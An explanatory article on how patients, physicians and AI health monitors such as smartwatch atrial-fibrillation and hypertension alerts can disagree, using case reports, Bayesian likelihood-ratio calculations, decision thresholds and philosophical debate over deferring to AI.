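# When patient, physician and AI monitor disagree about the same physiological condition

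## What each party knows and how their readings can differ

An AI monitor is software that turns continuous or repeated body measurements into a score, an alert or a diagnosis. The term covers hospital systems that compute risk scores from patients' vital signs, implants that record heart rhythm, and consumer watches that send alerts about possible heart disease. The patient feels the body from inside, and the physician examines it. Patient, physician and monitor each produce a reading, meaning a conclusion about the patient's condition drawn from the evidence that party has. The three readings do not always match.

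*Are EDs bombarded with Apple Watch Afib alerts?* (Fiore, 2022) describes how Paul Chernoff, who was in his early sixties, got an alert from his Apple Watch during a video call in June 2022. The alert reported a heart rate of 142 beats per minute and possible atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of squeezing, so blood can pool there and clot. Chernoff felt fine, but he went to a hospital, partly because his brother has the same disorder. Emergency doctors confirmed atrial fibrillation and admitted him because his blood pressure was also low. The next day, a cardiologist saw from his medical history that low blood pressure was normal for him and concluded that he had not needed the hospital. The episode would probably pass by itself, and Chernoff had no major risk factors for stroke, the main danger. The cardiologist advised him to turn off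 the watch's detection feature.

The alert was correct, and so was the patient's report that he felt well, but a physician still thought the alert had led to the wrong outcome.

### The evidence each party has

A patient's evidence is their sensations and personal history. Only the patient can say at first hand whether they feel palpitations or breathlessness. They also know what was happening when a symptom began and which relatives had something similar. But sensations are a poor guide to causes. In *Watching my heart*, Tort (2026) recalls feeling skips and thuds in his chest and not knowing whether they came from stress or a heart attack. He often took them for signs of high blood pressure when his heart was out of rhythm. Many conditions cause no sensation. *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring* cites a screening of 1.5 million adults in which about a third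 had high blood pressure, and more than two in five of those did not know it.

The physician has examination, tests, the medical record and training, and can combine them, as Chernoff's cardiologist did. The physician's main limitation is time with the patient. In Newsmax's *Smartwatches Detect Dangerous Heart Rhythm Problems* (2026), the cardiologist Laurence Epstein called an office electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, "a three-second snapshot" of a life. The trial he was commenting on gives an idea of how much a snapshot can miss. Researchers at Amsterdam University Medical Center gave Apple Watches to 219 people aged 65 and over with a high risk of stroke, and left 218 similar people to usual care. After six months, doctors had diagnosed a rhythm disorder in 21 of the watch wearers, more than half of whom had no symptoms. They had diagnosed five people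 in the usual-care group, all with symptoms that helped lead to the diagnosis. Without the watch, the physician's evidence depended heavily on patients reporting symptoms.

A monitor starts from a physical signal. Most watches shine light into the wrist to track changes in blood flow, a method called photoplethysmography, as NDTV's *Can Your Smartwatch Detect An Irregular Heartbeat?* (2026) explains. The software then calculates the timing of the heartbeats and looks for irregular patterns. Many monitors finally classify the signal with a trained model, a program whose settings are derived from many past examples. The great advantage of a monitor is that it keeps measuring while the wearer sleeps or sits in a meeting. But movement, a loose strap or a few harmless extra beats can distort the signal, and a rhythm alert doesn't show why the rhythm is irregular or what treatment would help. The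 monitor also doesn't account for how the wearer feels unless someone types it in. Physicians usually cannot inspect the model. A doctor at Houston Methodist, a hospital system in Texas, said of the software behind such notifications that clinicians have "no insight on how those algorithms were created."

The evidence from the patient, physician and monitor often comes from different times, too. NDTV cites a study of 24-hour heart recordings from 23,847 Indian adults in which the median episode of atrial fibrillation lasted about 14 minutes. An alert at two in the morning and a normal ECG at ten may therefore both be accurate. Chernoff's fibrillation had stopped by the time he had an ECG at the cardiologist's office, two days after his hospital stay.

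### Disease and illness

Parties can also seem to disagree because they are describing different things. Writers on medicine began to separate disease from illness in the 1970s. *So Many Faces, Phases, and Facets, Sickness Behavior Beyond Disciplines* traces versions of the distinction to the philosopher Christopher Boorse and the general practitioner Marshall Marinker, who in 1975 defined disease as a pathological process and illness as an entirely personal experience of being unwell. In *Disease and illness. Distinctions between professional and popular ideas of sickness* (1977), the psychiatrist Leon Eisenberg wrote that doctors diagnose and treat diseases, which are abnormalities in the structure or function of organs and systems, while patients suffer illnesses, which are experiences of change in how they are and in what they feel able to do.

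A person can have a disease without feeling ill, or feel ill without any disease that medicine can find. Kleinman, Eisenberg and Good pointed out in *Culture, Illness, and Care* that similar damage to an organ can produce very different reports of pain, and wrote that half of doctor's visits are for complaints with no ascertainable biological basis.

Megan Buchholz had atrial fibrillation (AFib) but did not feel ill. *When her smartwatch indicated she might be in AFib* (Daniel, 2022) describes how an alert woke her at three in the morning and she thought, "I don't feel bad, and I'm sure I'm not in AFib." Her pulse was around 180, and a hospital ECG showed atrial fibrillation. She was right that she did not feel bad, and no ECG could have shown otherwise. But her belief that she was not in AFib was a guess about her heart based on how she felt, and it was wrong.

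Patients can also misread what physicians say. Hofmann (2021), in *Vagueness in Medicine*, gives the example of a physician who says "I cannot find disease" to a patient who hears "you are not ill". The physician is reporting the result of a search, but the patient takes it as a denial of what they feel. Hofmann also notes that medicine has gradually widened the word disease to include risk factors and precursors that nobody feels. A watch that screens for high blood pressure is looking for such a condition, so mismatches between its results and how people feel are to be expected.

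The distinction resolves only some disputes, because a patient can be wrong about an organ and a physician can be wrong about what the patient feels.

### Signal, condition and action

Even when everyone is talking about the body, they may disagree about whether the signal is accurate, what condition it shows, or what to do. It helps to identify which question is in dispute, because each takes different evidence to resolve.

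Some disputes are about the signal itself. *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* (Avidan, Weizman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a recording of a normal heart rhythm with electrical noise along its baseline, which the watch's software had labelled atrial fibrillation. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a technology columnist gave the chatbot ten years of watch data, asked for a heart-health grade and received an F. His doctor disagreed, and put his risk of a heart attack so low that his insurer would probably refuse to pay for a further test. Much of the bad grade came from the watch's estimate of how much oxygen he could use in exercise, which independent researchers have found to be 13% too low on average. His recorded resting heart rate also swung whenever he bought a new watch,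 which suggests that part of the trend came from the devices. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B, though OpenAI said it could not reproduce such swings.

An accurate signal can still fail to establish what condition a patient has. In Hofmann's example, an enlarged heart may be a sign of disease in one person and of high performance in an athlete. In Chernoff's case, low blood pressure concerned the emergency doctors, while the cardiologist, who had the patient's history, recognised it as normal for that patient. Resolving the disagreement required context, rather than more measurements of the same kind. How far an accurate alert should raise the odds of a condition depends on its likelihood ratio, the number by which a test result multiplies those odds.

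People who agree on every fact can still disagree about what to do. Gregory Marcus, a heart-rhythm specialist whom Fiore interviewed, says an episode of atrial fibrillation is not in itself a reason to visit an emergency department. The doctors who admitted Chernoff did not dispute the diagnosis, but they disagreed with his cardiologist about how much caution it called for. For this reason, Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object to settling conflicts between physicians and AI by asking which has epistemic authority, the standing that gives others reason to believe something because that party says so. A decision to admit someone to intensive care, they point out, can depend on the patient's expectations and the number of free beds as well as the prognosis, and being more accurate does not qualify either party to weigh those factors.

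### Who dissents from whom

If each party gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the condition is present, there are eight possible combinations of answers. All three parties agree in two of them, and in the other six, one party disagrees with the other two.

| Patient | Physician | Monitor | Who dissents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody | Palpitations, with fibrillation on both watch and clinic ECG |
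| No | No | No | Nobody | A routine check-up with no symptoms and no alerts |
| No | Yes | Yes | Patient | A fast, irregular rhythm that the person does not feel |
| Yes | No | No | Patient | Odd sensations while every recording is normal |
| Yes | No | Yes | Physician | Short episodes that end before the clinic ECG |
| No | Yes | No | Physician | A high cuff reading in the clinic, with no symptoms or alert |
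| No | No | Yes | Monitor | Repeated alerts, no symptoms, a normal clinic ECG |
| Yes | Yes | No | Monitor | Palpitations, and fibrillation on a tracing that software labelled normal |

Buchholz was the only one who disagreed, and she was mistaken about her heart. One of Marcus's patients disagreed in the other direction. He had treated her for extra heartbeats, and at a follow-up she said she sometimes felt a bit off. Her watch data from those moments showed no sign that the extra beats had returned, although she really had felt off, and he decided against further monitoring.

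Tort's case is close to one in which only the physician finds nothing wrong. He felt his heart beating abnormally, but the ECGs at his appointments were always normal, and his fibrillation went undiagnosed until a hospital stay with continuous heart monitoring. A physician can also be the only one to detect a condition. Apple warns in its user guide that the watch cannot identify every instance of high blood pressure, so a cuff in the clinic may detect what both wearer and watch have missed. Cuff readings can also mislead, because some people's blood pressure changes during a clinical visit (the "white coat" effect).

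A teaching case from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes Ms. Hopkins, a 72-year-old with high blood pressure. Her watch has alerted her to an abnormal heart rhythm three times in a month. She felt nothing each time, and her ECG at the office is normal. She does not trust the watch, but her sister has atrial fibrillation, and she wants to know whether she needs more tests.

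When patient, physician and monitor disagree, the majority can be wrong. In masked hypertension, blood pressure is normal in the doctor's office but high outside it. A patient who feels well and a physician with a normal cuff reading may both conclude that the pressure is normal, while a monitor that tracks it at home correctly detects that it is high. *Beyond the Apnea-Hypopnea Index*, a review of high blood pressure in people with sleep apnoea, cites a meta-analysis of more than 15,000 participants in which masked hypertension roughly doubled the risk of cardiovascular death. That risk was statistically indistinguishable from the risk when blood pressure was high both in and out of the office.

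### What "final authority" can refer to

People who ask which party should have the final say may mean any of four decisions. The first is how to describe the experience, as Chernoff did when he reported no dizziness or shortness of breath. The second is what diagnosis to record, which his doctors decided when they confirmed atrial fibrillation. The third is whether to trigger an alarm or start a protocol, which software did in his case with no human involved. The fourth is whether to accept or refuse treatment. Chernoff went to the hospital, stayed there, and had to decide whether to follow the advice to switch the detection off.

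There is no obvious reason for one party to hold all four. A monitor may be well suited to raising an alarm at night but not to deciding whether a person stays in hospital. Legal powers match some of these divisions, but a rule about who may sign a diagnosis does not make the diagnosis correct.

### Reference standards, and physicians who disagree

To judge whether a reading is right, researchers have to compare it with a reference standard, the test or expert judgement that a study treats as the truth. Measured against that standard, sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Errors in the reference standard can make both figures inaccurate.

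Sometimes there is a very good standard for checking a monitor's reading. *Consumer-facing Diagnostic Sensors in a Patient with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator* reports on a dentist whose watch alerted him to an irregular heart rhythm in 2019, while he had no symptoms. The stored record from his implanted defibrillator showed that he had been in atrial fibrillation, which ended by itself. An ordinary ECG at his appointment the next day would probably have missed it.

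In other cases, which party counts as correct depends on the reference standard. When a home monitor flags masked hypertension, the alert is a false alarm if judged by an office cuff but a correct detection if judged by round-the-clock readings. There is a good argument for using round-the-clock readings, since *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring* notes that readings taken outside the office predict outcomes better. No instrument can provide as clear a standard for pain or stress, which also complicates studies that compare monitors with patients' own reports.

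The reference standard is very often one or more physicians. Avidan and colleagues asked 196 primary care physicians in Israel to interpret 40 smartwatch ECGs, and compared their readings with those of two consultant cardiologists, with a third to resolve disagreements. The primary care physicians had a sensitivity of 74.2% for atrial fibrillation, missing about one case in four, and a specificity of 85.0%. They could also see the watch's own label, and when it was wrong, their odds of misreading a fibrillation tracing were about 32 times higher. The researchers deliberately chose tracings so that half the labels were wrong, which is far from everyday practice. Still, a physician who agrees with a monitor after seeing its output may not have given an independent reading.

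Specialists also disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites earlier findings that pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall and 48% on borderline abnormal cells, and that disagreement in radiology runs at roughly 30 to 40%. The paper's own study used HealthBench, a dataset in which physicians judge whether a chatbot's answers to health questions meet set criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so very little of the disagreement came from some doctors being stricter than others. Judging chatbot answers is a different task from diagnosing patients, so the HealthBench figures apply only loosely to diagnosis.

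Missing information did make a modest difference. When a case lacked context or its wording was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Chernoff's doctors fit that pattern fairly well. The cardiologist who thought the admission unnecessary had taken into account one line in the medical history about the patient's usual blood pressure.

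## How much an alert should change a diagnosis

Background information, such as Chernoff's medical history, also affects what an alert means, because every patient has some probability of having the condition before any device gives a reading. Bayes' rule is a formula for how much new evidence should change that probability. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25.

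Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an alert is the share of people with the condition who get one, divided by the share of people without the condition who get one. This equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). The likelihood ratio of no alert is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the condition, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

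### The Apple Watch and high blood pressure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) cleared an Apple Watch feature that notifies people who may have high blood pressure (hypertension) without knowing it, though the watch does not measure blood pressure. According to Apple (2025), the watch makes a 60-second optical recording about every two hours, and a trained model scores each recording for signs of hypertension. The software averages the scores over 30 days and sends an alert if the average passes a threshold.

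Apple tested the feature on 1,863 people with no earlier diagnosis, who wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. The cuff readings showed hypertension in 585 of them, and the watch alerted 241 of those, a sensitivity of 41.2%. Of the 1,278 people without hypertension, 1,179 got no alert, a specificity of 92.3%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.412 ÷ 0.077 = 5.35 for an alert and 0.588 ÷ 0.923 = 0.64 for no alert.

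In February 2026, Jordana Cohen, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues published an analysis in the medical journal JAMA that applied these ratios to the US population, using starting probabilities from a national health survey. According to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*, their sample of 3,983 people represented 127 million adults who were eligible to use the feature and had no known hypertension.

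In *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026), 45% of people aged 60 and over had undiagnosed hypertension, which is odds of 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82. An alert multiplies those odds by 5.35 to give 4.4, or a probability of 81%. Without an alert, the odds are multiplied by 0.64 to give 0.52, or 34%. Of 1,000 such people, 450 have hypertension and 185 of them get an alert, as do 42 of the 550 who don't have it. So 185 of the 227 alerts are correct, but 265 people with hypertension get no alert.

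The table also includes two groups from *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?*, an account by the University of Utah, where Cohen's co-author Adam Bress works.

| Group | Probability before | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

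An alert that is probably right for a 65-year-old is slightly more likely to be wrong than right for a 25-year-old, even assuming the watch performs equally well on both.

In disputes with physicians, a missing alert matters at least as much as an alert. Cohen told Healthcare Brew's *Wearable hypertension alerts aren’t meeting their promise, experts say* that several of her patients had responded to a diagnosis of hypertension with "my watch didn't alert me". For a patient over 60, the missing alert is only weak evidence against the diagnosis, since about one in three people that age who get no alert have hypertension. The software also sends no alert when it has too little data to make an assessment. The *Review Summary* (2026) from PMDA, Japan's medical device regulator, reports that 83 of the 1,942 people in Apple's study had insufficient data, and 15 of those 83 had hypertension.

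The single likelihood ratio of 5.35 is also a simplification. The FDA's summary shows that, after adjustment for other differences, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people, and specificity was 1.09 times. Sensitivity and specificity of 52% and 86% in the older group and 36% and 94% in the younger would fit those ratios. The likelihood ratio of an alert would then be about 3.7 for older people and 6 for younger ones. An alert would raise the probability of hypertension to 75% instead of 81% for a person over 60, and to 49% instead of 47% for a person under 30. The broad conclusion still holds, but the published probabilities are less exact than they look. Cohen's team, quoted in The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert*, listed their reliance on Apple's accuracy estimates as a limitation.

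The figures also describe the 2025 version of the feature. Christoffel reported in August that the FDA was reviewing an upgrade (*watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better*, 2026).

### Combining the three readings

If several readings of the same condition are independent, Bayes' rule lets us multiply the starting odds by each reading's likelihood ratio in turn. Bress says that people usually cannot feel high blood pressure, so a patient's report of feeling well has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and hardly changes the odds of hypertension. The same report could lower the odds considerably for a condition that usually causes symptoms.

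A trial of a newer Google watch system also tested the physician's initial office cuff check. Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* announced the system in November 2026. *Smartwatch AI Outperforms In-Clinic Hypertension Screening* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, which compared each method with round-the-clock monitoring in 196 people. The office check had a sensitivity of 55.3% and a specificity of 90%, so a high office reading has a likelihood ratio of about 5.5 and a normal one about 0.5. The watch system had a higher sensitivity, 65.8%, at the same specificity.

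The next table combines the office check with Apple's alert for a patient who feels well. It treats the readings as independent and uses ratios from two studies, so it illustrates the method but is not a guide for individual patients.

| Apple Watch | Office cuff | Probability at 60 and over | Probability under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | High | 96% | 83% |
| Alert | Normal | 68% | 30% |
| No alert | High | 74% | 36% |
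| No alert | Normal | 21% | 5% |

In the second row, only the monitor indicates hypertension. The patient feels fine and the physician's cuff reading is normal, yet hypertension is more likely than not in the older patient and fairly unlikely in the younger one. Counting how many of the three indicate hypertension would give the same answer for both patients. The third row covers patients who tell Cohen their watch did not alert them. For someone over 60, a high cuff reading alone would give an 82% probability of hypertension, and the absence of an alert only lowers it to 74%.

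Much depends on how well the physician measures blood pressure. Healthcare Brew cites a 2023 study in which high-quality office measurements detected 71% of people with undiagnosed hypertension, compared with 55.3% in the Google trial. A careful cuff reading and a rushed one have different likelihood ratios, as do two models of watch, so it makes little sense to ask whether physicians or watches are more reliable in general.

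### When the readings are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is legitimate only if one reading carries no information about the other once we know whether the patient has the condition. Among people with hypertension, those with an alert must be no more likely to have a high cuff reading than those without one, and the same must hold among people without hypertension. If that fails, the correct calculation is:

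Combined ratio = ratio of the alert × ratio of the examination among people who have already had an alert

Suppose a physician always agrees with the alert. Among patients with an alert, agreement is then equally likely with or without hypertension, so the second ratio is 1. Treating the agreement as an independent finding of equal strength would mean multiplying by 5.35 twice, which gives a patient under 30 a probability of 82% when the evidence supports only 47%. Real physicians fall somewhere between copying an alert and ignoring it, and the tendency to copy is known as automation bias. A physician's findings are stronger evidence if they were written down before the physician saw the monitor's output, even if the words in the record are the same.

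Training can also make a model's errors depend on physicians' errors. If developers train a model on physicians' labels, and those physicians tend to overlook some form of a disease, the model will probably learn to overlook it too. When a physician and the model then agree that nothing is wrong, treating their agreement as independent evidence counts the same mistake twice. A study that uses similar physicians as its reference standard will not reveal this. Apple's hypertension model avoids this particular problem because its developers used readings from home blood pressure cuffs.

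Even so, a watch and a cuff may be wrong about the same people. By Apple's counts, 308 of the 1,278 people without hypertension had elevated pressure, just below the cut-off, but they received 53 of the 99 false alerts. A small cuff error would also be most likely to put people in this group above the cut-off. Two positive readings are therefore weaker evidence of hypertension than the 96% and 83% in the table suggest, although a person near the cut-off may still benefit from knowing about it.

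A physician's overall judgement normally takes account of the patient's age and history. If we start from the probability of hypertension in people over 60 and then apply a ratio for "the physician thinks it is hypertension", we count age twice. A ratio for a specific finding, such as the cuff reading, is much safer.

Adding more AI systems doesn't necessarily help. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined systems in which several language models take the roles of specialists and discuss a case. Across 14,400 cases, the models repeated their initial views in 98.42% instead of re-examining the evidence, and the group suppressed a correct minority view in about 5%. The study used medical questions and images rather than continuous monitoring, but in either setting, agreement among five models that repeat one another provides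 little more evidence than one model's view.

### How false alarms accumulate

A monitor that checks someone every day has many chances to be wrong, so even a highly specific one can give most healthy users a false alarm. Assume that its specificity is 99%, meaning a healthy person has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, and that the days are independent. The chance of getting through 30 days without a false alarm is then 0.99³⁰, or 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one. Over a year, the chance of at least one rises to 97%.

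*Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* followed 3,820 people in Japan with hypertension who recorded their own ECGs at home for three months. The device alerted 1,700 of them to possible atrial fibrillation at least once. Physicians who reviewed the recordings confirmed it in 220 of these people, or about 13%.

However, assuming that errors are independent can exaggerate the problem. Apple's feature gives a verdict every 30 days with a specificity of 92.3%. If the errors were independent, only 62% of people without hypertension would get through six such periods without an alert. In a longer study of 187 people without hypertension, the figure was 86.4% after adjustment, according to the FDA's summary. Most of those who got a false alert got it in the first month, and new false alerts tended to become rarer afterwards. The likely explanation is that errors recur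 in the same people, because the software consistently mistakes something about their blood flow for a sign of hypertension.

This makes life easier for most users, but it also makes a second alert from the same watch poor confirmation of the first. Both may reflect the same quirk, so the second alert's likelihood ratio is probably much nearer to 1. A cuff reading is subject to different errors, so it can give the patient more information. Consistent with this, Bress advises physicians whose patients bring in an alert to take a high-quality cuff reading in the office and then consider measurements outside it.

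The likelihood ratio of 5.35 applies to an alert within a single 30-day period. In the longer study, 13.6% of people without hypertension had at least one alert over six periods, compared with 7.7% over one period in the main study. Sensitivity over the six periods would have to reach 73% to give the same ratio. One alert in a year of use is therefore weaker evidence than one alert in a single 30-day test, unless the extra months also find many more true cases.

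### From probability to action

Even a perfectly calculated probability does not determine what to do. *How do physicians decide to treat*, a study of medical decisions, uses the example of a sore throat that may come from a streptococcal infection. It explains that there must be some probability of infection at which a physician is indifferent between giving antibiotics and withholding them. Above that probability, treatment is the better choice.

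The threshold follows from two quantities. Let B be the benefit of treatment to a person who has the disease, after subtracting side effects, and let H be the harm of treatment to a person who does not have it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + H) > H, and therefore:

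p > H ÷ (H + B)

The threshold is 20% if the benefit is four times the harm, and 50% if they are equal. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) showed that there are two thresholds when a test is available. The physician should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. Between them, the test is worth doing because its result could change the decision.

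Suppose an alert has raised the probability that a person under 30 has hypertension to 47%. Checking with a cuff does almost no harm, so if its benefit is 20 times its harm, the threshold is about 5% and the person should do it. If the watch had given no alert, the probability would be 10%, which is still high enough to justify a routine check. The threshold for starting long-term medication is higher and depends on how someone weighs benefit against harm. A physician who thinks the benefit is four times the harm has a threshold of 20%, and would treat at 47%. A patient who dreads side effects and puts the harm at one and a half times the benefit has a threshold of 60%, and would refuse. They can agree on the probability and still disagree about treatment, but both should want cuff readings before deciding on medication.

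Experts disagree about Apple's alerts in much the same way. In *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, Folmsbee imagines 10 million users, 20% of whom have undiagnosed hypertension. The feature would correctly alert 820,000 people and wrongly alert 640,000, so an alert would be right 56% of the time. Folmsbee, who works in primary care, objects that all of these people would compete with acutely ill patients for appointments. Cohen told Healthcare Brew that, at worst, a false alert leads to a blood pressure check the person should have anyway, and that finding more cases matters more than avoiding false alerts.

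Cohen and Folmsbee use nearly the same accuracy figures but disagree about H, especially about whether it includes the harm to other patients from a longer wait. Cohen's argument seems stronger when people can check their blood pressure with a home cuff or at a pharmacy, and Folmsbee's seems stronger when each alert takes up a doctor's appointment.

The benefit of acting early can also be smaller than it looks. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, cites a trial in which doctors started chemotherapy earlier because of a rise in CA-125, a blood marker of ovarian cancer, but overall survival did not improve. If acting early has no benefit, B is zero and the threshold is 100%, so even a certain diagnosis would not justify acting early. The review recommends that any threshold for action come with a statement of how many false alarms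 are acceptable, how often testing will be repeated and whether the action is reversible.

### Letting the patient set the threshold

The developer usually chooses the point at which a monitor sends an alert. Apple favoured high specificity, and its study had preset goals of 30% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity, according to PMDA. This means accepting many missed cases to avoid false alerts, the opposite of the priority Cohen recommends for hypertension.

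Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a proposal by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and her colleagues to let patients' values influence the decision. Patients would fill in a short questionnaire before an examination, asking, for example, whether they would rather risk complications from treating a benign tumour than miss a cancerous one. A patient who wants to avoid treatment might have a threshold of 90%, while a patient who fears a missed disease might have a much lower threshold.

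Under this formula, any fixed threshold implies a value judgement about harm and benefit, whether or not its programmers intended one. A threshold of 90% makes sense only if the harm of unnecessary action is nine times the benefit of necessary action. Stanford HAI also describes software that recommends follow-up when the probability of cancer passes 80%, which implies that the harm is four times the benefit. Few patients would accept that ratio for a follow-up scan, though some might for major surgery.

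Creel and her colleagues prefer that the software give the doctor the probability, so that doctor and patient can apply a threshold together. Focus groups of patients rejected the alternatives that left the doctor out. Another reason to report the probability is that the likelihood ratio of an alert depends on the monitor's threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. If two patients choose different thresholds, their identical alerts differ in strength as evidence, and a doctor who does not know the thresholds cannot interpret either alert properly.

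Patients' preferences are hard to measure. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between living in poorer health for certain and taking a chance on either normal health or death. The interviewer varies the odds until the person has no preference between the two options, and those odds give a value for the poorer state of health. Such methods take time, and the answers can change with the wording of the question. Population surveys are easier to run, but their averages may not match an individual patient's values.

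Averages are especially unhelpful when people disagree as much as they do about false alarms, because a threshold halfway between their preferences might suit hardly anyone. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026) asked physicians and members of the public in Sweden what minimum accuracy they would accept from medical AI in different situations. *Medical AI faces higher accuracy demands* reports that some respondents demanded perfect specificity, while others accepted or even preferred very low specificity.

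Personal thresholds work best for decisions whose consequences fall mostly on the patient, such as whether to do a cuff check at home or take long-term medication. They work less well when one person's alerts use up appointments or nurses' attention that other patients need. No threshold setting should change the estimated probability of the diagnosis, because a patient's dislike of treatment is a reason to act differently but not evidence about their blood pressure.

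## Arguments about whether a physician should defer to the AI

Under Bayes' rule, a physician weighs a monitor's output along with other evidence. Some philosophers argue that a physician who knows a system to be more accurate should stop weighing the evidence and adopt the system's answer. Others want physicians to keep the power to override the system, or to consult a colleague whenever they disagree with it. Most of this work concerns systems that read scans or recommend treatments, but a physician who doubts a monitor's alert has the same options.

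### A small clot and a fear of bleeding

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) tests these positions on an invented case, drafted with help from clinical experts. A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in a minor artery of the lung.

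Untreated acute pulmonary embolism kills up to 30% of patients. The standard treatment is an anticoagulant, which hinders clotting and so makes bleeding more likely. But clots as small as this one may not always need treatment, especially in people who bleed easily. The evidence is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

The hospital's physicians have used an AI system, PE-TER, for more than five years, and it performs about as well as they do. (As far as Pozzi and colleagues know, no real system chooses treatment for this condition.) PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr. Parker, an experienced physician, would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely. The patient looks stable to her and, after bad experiences with anticoagulants, fears bleeding.

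Dr. Parker and PE-TER agree on the diagnosis, and they may also agree on the risks. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the full dose lowers the chance of a serious complication from the clot by three percentage points and raises the chance of a major bleed by two. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should take the drug, but someone who considers a bleed twice as bad should not, because the two points of bleeding then count as four, which outweighs the three-point benefit.

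The case leaves unclear whether PE-TER accounted for the patient's earlier bleeding. PE-TER can adjust its advice for people at high risk of bleeding, but Pozzi and colleagues describe it as comparing this patient with others who were stable and generally healthy. If it did not account for the earlier bleeding, it made an error, and Dr. Parker has good grounds for setting its advice aside. She has more reason to reconsider if it did and still advised the full dose.

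### The argument for following the system

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are about equally good at judging it. On a common view, when peers disagree, each should give the other's opinion equal weight and become less confident. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, come close to treating physician and algorithm as peers. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. The dermatologist cannot easily tell how much weight the algorithm deserves without knowing how it reached its result. But the opinions of several expert clinicians were probably used to train and validate it, so "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice."

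The point about several experts has some merit. If five experts are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 94% of the time, so an algorithm that reproduced the majority's verdict would be more accurate than any one of them. But like any model trained on physicians' labels, it would repeat the mistakes they share. Grote and Berens also argue that such algorithms involve trade-offs and do not straightforwardly improve decisions.

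Peers could also pool their opinions. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* suggests adding the physician's probability for each possible diagnosis to the algorithm's and rescaling the totals. If the physician gives a diagnosis 30% and the algorithm gives it 90%, the pooled figure is 60%. This makes sense when both have judged the same evidence, but it can go wrong when their evidence differs. Suppose a diagnosis starts at 50%, and the physician and the algorithm each have an independent finding that would raise it to 80%. Averaging leaves it at 80%, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four for each finding and gives 94%. Dr. Parker has spoken to the patient and PE-TER has compared the case with many others, so they are not peers in the strict sense, and averaging their probabilities has no special justification.

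Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, make the stronger claim that physicians would have an epistemic obligation, meaning a duty about what to believe, to follow an AI system that surpasses human experts. They assume that such systems will eventually be more accurate, more reliable and better informed than the best physicians in some areas of medicine. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt an expert's opinion, because the expert knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If an AI system surpasses the expert in these respects, they argue, it takes over the expert's role. The duty holds only if everything else is equal, and they mention two things that might outweigh it: practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, and a patient's right to withdraw from AI-assisted care.

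Bjerring and Busch's main concern is that a duty to defer to black-box AI would require physicians to violate the ideals of patient-centred medicine, in which physician and patient share information and deliberate together. People cannot meaningfully understand how a black-box system works, so the physician receives a conclusion but no reasoning to share with the patient. They leave open whether medicine should insist on transparent systems, hope for better explanations or relax its ideals.

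The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the system is better informed than the physician. Bjerring and Busch cite a study of retinal scans in which an AI system had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. They also note that the gap shrank considerably when the clinicians could use patients' histories and notes, as they normally would. They set this aside by supposing that future systems will have more information than any expert. PE-TER doesn't meet their conditions, because it is only about as good as the hospital's physicians and doesn't have the information the patient gave Dr. Parker. Their argument therefore doesn't oblige her to defer, and her case is not quite a fair test of it.

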